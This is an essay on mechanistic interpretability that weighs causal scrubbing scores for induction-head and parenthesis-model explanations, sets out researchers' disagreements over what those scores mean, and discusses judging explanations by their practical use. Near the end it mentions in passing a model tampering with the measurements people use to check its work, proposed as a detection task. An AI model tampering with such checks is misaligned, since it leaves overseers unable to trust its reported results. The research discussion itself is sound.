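In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) looked for competing explanations in networks small enough to list every candidate. The networks computed Boolean functions, which turn true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. Several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Starting from the algorithm didn't give a unique explanation either, because several algorithms fitted one network and one algorithm fitted different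 parts of its activations. The researchers suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. An exhaustive search is impossible in a language model, so these results don't show how common competing explanations are there.

Two descriptions can also fit the same activations when only one of them matches the calculation. Lucius Bushnaq gave an example in the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a 2023 dialogue between Ryan Greenblatt, Nanda, Shlegeris and colleagues. Imagine a model that draws animals. Its first half turns a request into fifty numbers, such as furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever shape those numbers describe. A method that looks for recurring patterns in the second half might find one for giraffes and another for elephants, although the drawing algorithm uses neither concept.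 Setting the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn would reveal the difference, because the model would draw one even if its training data contained no unicorns. Causal scrubbing might never produce that combination of numbers, because it replaces activations with others from the dataset.

Larger language models may also have more than one way to copy a word. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes token induction heads, which copy single tokens, from concept induction heads, which carry the representation of a whole word. The researchers patch a head's output into a new text. If this makes only the next copied token more likely, the head is copying a token. If it also makes the token after that more likely, the head is probably carrying the whole word. A test that measures only the next token can't separate the two, and a hypothesis that names one of them could score well where both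 would give the right answer.

### Disagreement among researchers

A few months after the project, Shlegeris commented on Redwood Research's main post that his biggest regret was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. He could no longer say whether the explanations were basically wrong or mostly right with minor omissions. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored around 95%, but he remembered "numbers like 20% and 50%" for induction and the parenthesis model.

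The published scores are higher. The textbook hypothesis recovered 35%, and the most detailed account of the parenthesis model recovered 72%. Shlegeris doesn't say which experiments he had in mind, so he may have been recalling unpublished ones. The difference matters more for the refined induction hypotheses than for the textbook one, which is still far below 95%. The refined hypotheses recovered 86% to 91%, which is close to the level that would have reassured him.

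By January 2024, Shlegeris had reached a firmer view. In a review of the post, he wrote that its main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which had led Redwood to abandon the subject a few months later, and he was glad it had. He still considered the score by far the most reasonable measure available. But he thought that nobody had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that nobody was likely to. If so, there is little point in measuring faithfulness. He also suspected that other researchers had avoided the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad.

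His claim is about explanations that people can fully understand. When Thomas Kwa asked whether it also ruled out finding a small circuit without labelling what its parts do, as ACDC does, the person who replied was much less certain. Redwood's induction hypotheses fall between a full explanation and an unlabelled circuit, because they specify which tokens matter and which routes the information takes, but not how the learned matrices compare tokens.

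Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the post, agreed with much of the review but thought it understated later uses of the method. Chan had tested published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock, and found that they held up quite well. Others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These examples show that some explanations do well under causal scrubbing, though Chan gives no scores. They all involve toy or very small models, so they don't contradict what Shlegeris said about larger ones. Chan also agreed that frequent unfavourable results had discouraged people from using the method.

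Nanda welcomed causal scrubbing when it appeared but worried that its standard for a genuine circuit was too strict. In the 2023 dialogue he argued that some of the lost performance could come from side effects of the ablation, such as broken cancellation between heads. A Redwood participant saw no reason to blame the ablation rather than the hypothesis. Nanda was open to retraining the rest of the model around the proposed explanation. Retraining might let the model adjust to harmless disturbances, but it could also let the model learn to compensate for real gaps in the explanation.

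Nanda sees induction heads as evidence that models have some structure people can understand, even if it is messier than the textbook picture. A Redwood participant replied that there are no induction heads, if the term means heads that the induction hypothesis explains well. These views are compatible, because a head can be far from random and still do much more than induction.

Alexandre Variengien's position in *Some common confusion about induction heads* fits the experiments best. Variengien thinks the two-head mechanism is probably the best short description of these heads, meaning that no other choice of one path each for the queries, keys and values would recover more. But the heads use many other paths, and Variengien doesn't know whether the description is mostly true or covers only a small part of what happens.

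Redwood could have tested the claim about the best short description. In its model, each of the three inputs can come directly from the embedding or through one of eight first-layer heads, which gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 combinations. *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* reports only the textbook combination, so we don't know how its score compares with the others. A score of 35% would be much stronger evidence for the claim if the next best combination recovered 5% than if it recovered 33%.

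Variengien argues that if the mechanism is incomplete even in a two-layer model, a head's behaviour on repeated random tokens can't establish how a head in layer 28 of a far larger model works. GPT-2 Small already has four heads that score in the top tenth for both prefix matching and copying but play two different roles. In the indirect-object circuit, two of them send information through intermediate heads to the other two, which then copy a name to the output.

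### Does 35% mean mostly wrong?

In the textbook account, a previous-token head helps an induction head find the token to copy, and nothing else matters to the induction heads. Causal scrubbing tests both claims together by corrupting everything the account leaves out. A score of 35% is good evidence against the second claim but little evidence against the first. Elhage and colleagues had proposed the mechanism as a minimal version, so the test mainly refutes a stronger claim common in later retellings.

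Whether "35% recovered" means "mostly wrong" also depends on the baseline, and Redwood's parenthesis results show how much. About 26% of the test strings are balanced, so a model that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of 0.573. The last column below recalculates the scores with that loss as 0% recovered.

| Parenthesis hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Score against shuffled labels | Score against a constant guess |
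|---|---|---|---|---|
| What three heads compute | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| Adds detail about the inputs to two of them | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| Adds detail about the inputs to the third instead | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| Adds both kinds of detail | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |

Under the account that scored 72%, the scrubbed model has a higher loss than a model that doesn't use the string at all. It is still right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". Its loss is high because it is very confident when it is wrong. Redwood's researchers acknowledged the problem and expected that readjusting the model's confidence would make it better than a constant guess.

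Changing the baseline rescales the scores but keeps the hypotheses in the same order. The improvement from 35% to 86% in the induction study is therefore good evidence that the refined hypothesis is better under any baseline, but whether 35% is a low score depends on which baseline is used.

Scores also depend on how specific an explanation is. The drop from 88% to 72% in the table came from adding claims, so it doesn't mean that the researchers understood the model less well. Nanda described a similar drop for a head in GPT-2 Small that seems to suppress copying. An account that limited the head to this function explained 77% of its effect on ordinary text. A more specific account, which also restricted the information in the head's queries, explained only 30% to 40%. The extra claim about the queries caused most of the second account's shortfall, so that score alone could make copy suppression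 seem a worse description of the head than it is.

Making every replacement at once lowers scores further. In the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, one of the method's developers, evidently Shlegeris, described causal scrubbing as computing the most aggressive prediction a hypothesis makes. The developer regretted presenting the method as a test of hypotheses instead of a way to derive a strong prediction from them.

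A failed prediction shows that something in the hypothesis is wrong, but not how much. If the effects multiply, as they roughly did in the 2022 induction study, three claims that each recover 70% give a joint score of 34%. Two perfect claims and one that recovers 34% give the same score. These two hypotheses are flawed in very different ways, and "mostly wrong" doesn't describe either well.

The combined effect of errors can also exceed the sum of their separate effects. In the parenthesis model, adding detail about two heads raised the loss by 0.23, and adding detail about the third raised it by 0.38. Making both changes together raised it by 0.92, about 50% more than the sum of the separate increases. But in the induction study, the joint shortfall was smaller than the sum of the separate ones. How the errors interact depends on the network, so we can't infer from a joint score how accurate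 the individual claims are.

The 35% score therefore means that the textbook account is substantially incomplete for this model, at least on a fairly strict test. Its largest gap is that it leaves out the routes from the current token to the queries. That is a serious omission if the account is meant to specify how the model's components are connected, but less serious if it is meant to describe what the heads attend to.

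### How high a score should be

In the 2023 dialogue, Greenblatt argued that an explanation of a whole large model might need to recover about 99% of its performance. The reason is that simple knowledge of language accounts for most of the improvement over a crude baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that predicting words by their frequency gives a loss of 7.0, an older model has a loss of 2.1, and a newer and much more capable one has a loss of 2.0. The older model already achieves

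$$\frac{7.0 - 2.1}{7.0 - 2.0} = 98\%$$

of the newer model's improvement. An explanation of the newer model could score 98% and leave out everything that sets it apart, including whatever makes it dangerous. By Greenblatt's rough estimate, which he wanted to check, a loss of about 2% of performance was enough to turn GPT-4 into GPT-3.5.

Nanda found this compelling but doubted that the threshold had to be so high. He thought the difference between two such models probably came more from a few crucial places where the better one gets the answer right than from a slight improvement everywhere. If so, an explanation could cover those places and still have a mediocre average, or miss them and have an excellent one. This is a good reason to look at individual predictions, but it doesn't show what lower threshold would be safe.

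The 99% figure is for explanations of entire models, so it isn't a fair standard for Redwood's 35%, which is the score for two heads under a deliberately narrow baseline. But narrower explanations haven't reached 99% either. Rohin Shah remarked in the comments that circuits that stay meaningfully small don't recover 99% of the loss even for one piece of behaviour. Redwood's best induction hypothesis reached 91% by letting half of the first layer read the whole passage.

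John Wentworth, another commenter, supported a figure of about 99% for a different reason. He argued that if a few variables almost completely determine some part of a model, researchers can ignore everything else when they study that part, even before they know how it works. The closest result in the induction study is the 97% score for values that depend only on the attended token. This result nearly rules out the rest of the passage as a source of what the heads copy, and it remains useful however the queries and keys turn out to work.

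### Judging explanations by their use

If no score is obviously high enough, researchers could consider whether an explanation is useful. In his first comment on Redwood Research's post, Shlegeris proposed using causal scrubbing to search for good explanations, then judging the project by whether those explanations helped with a separate task. He compared this with language models, which developers train to predict text but judge largely by whether they can write and answer questions.

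He first suggested tasks that involved understanding a model, such as using the explanation to construct adversarial examples (inputs designed to make the model fail) or to tell which of two mechanisms had produced an answer. Later, having given up on faithful explanations, he suggested tasks that might not need an explanation, such as training a strong model well with help from a weaker one, or detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements people use to check its work.

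A Redwood participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* suggested a more direct test. Researchers would choose a task on which a large model does far better than a small one, explain how the large model performs the task, and add that explanation to the small model. If the small model then closed 80% of the gap, the explanation must have captured much of what the large model does better. This test avoids giving credit for ordinary grammar, which both models handle.

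Practical tests have an important advantage over loss recovered, because their results have an obvious meaning and other methods can compete on the same task. But a method can succeed without a correct explanation. One that treats activations as raw data might detect tampering well without anyone knowing why, and a false account of a circuit might happen to suggest a useful intervention. A correct explanation may also fail the test because it is irrelevant to the chosen task. Usefulness is the better standard for deciding which methods deserve investment, but a claim about how induction works still needs to be tested for truth.

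Nanda's expectations have also become more modest. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he no longer hoped to reverse-engineer models completely and now saw interpretability as one useful tool among many. He had once expected a low chance of an enormous benefit, and now expected a high chance of a moderate one. On that view, a partial explanation can be worth having, but researchers have to show that it is useful compared with other tools.

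It is still unclear whether a better score makes an explanation of induction more useful. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say they haven't connected their score to any application. They compare the score to a language model's training loss, which is related to the model's performance on other tasks but doesn't fully determine it. They propose measuring how accurate an explanation must be to help people construct adversarial examples.

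The induction hypotheses would suit such an experiment because they make different predictions. The textbook account alone suggests that an earlier "Newport Folk" will mislead the model when the text reaches "Newport Jazz". The three-token account can also predict which continuation of "York" the model will favour when the two earlier uses followed different words, which the textbook account can't. Predicting that head 1.5 will copy "Batiste" after the first "Mr." requires the parroting hypothesis. If texts built from the more detailed accounts misled the model more often, the extra points would have a practical meaning.
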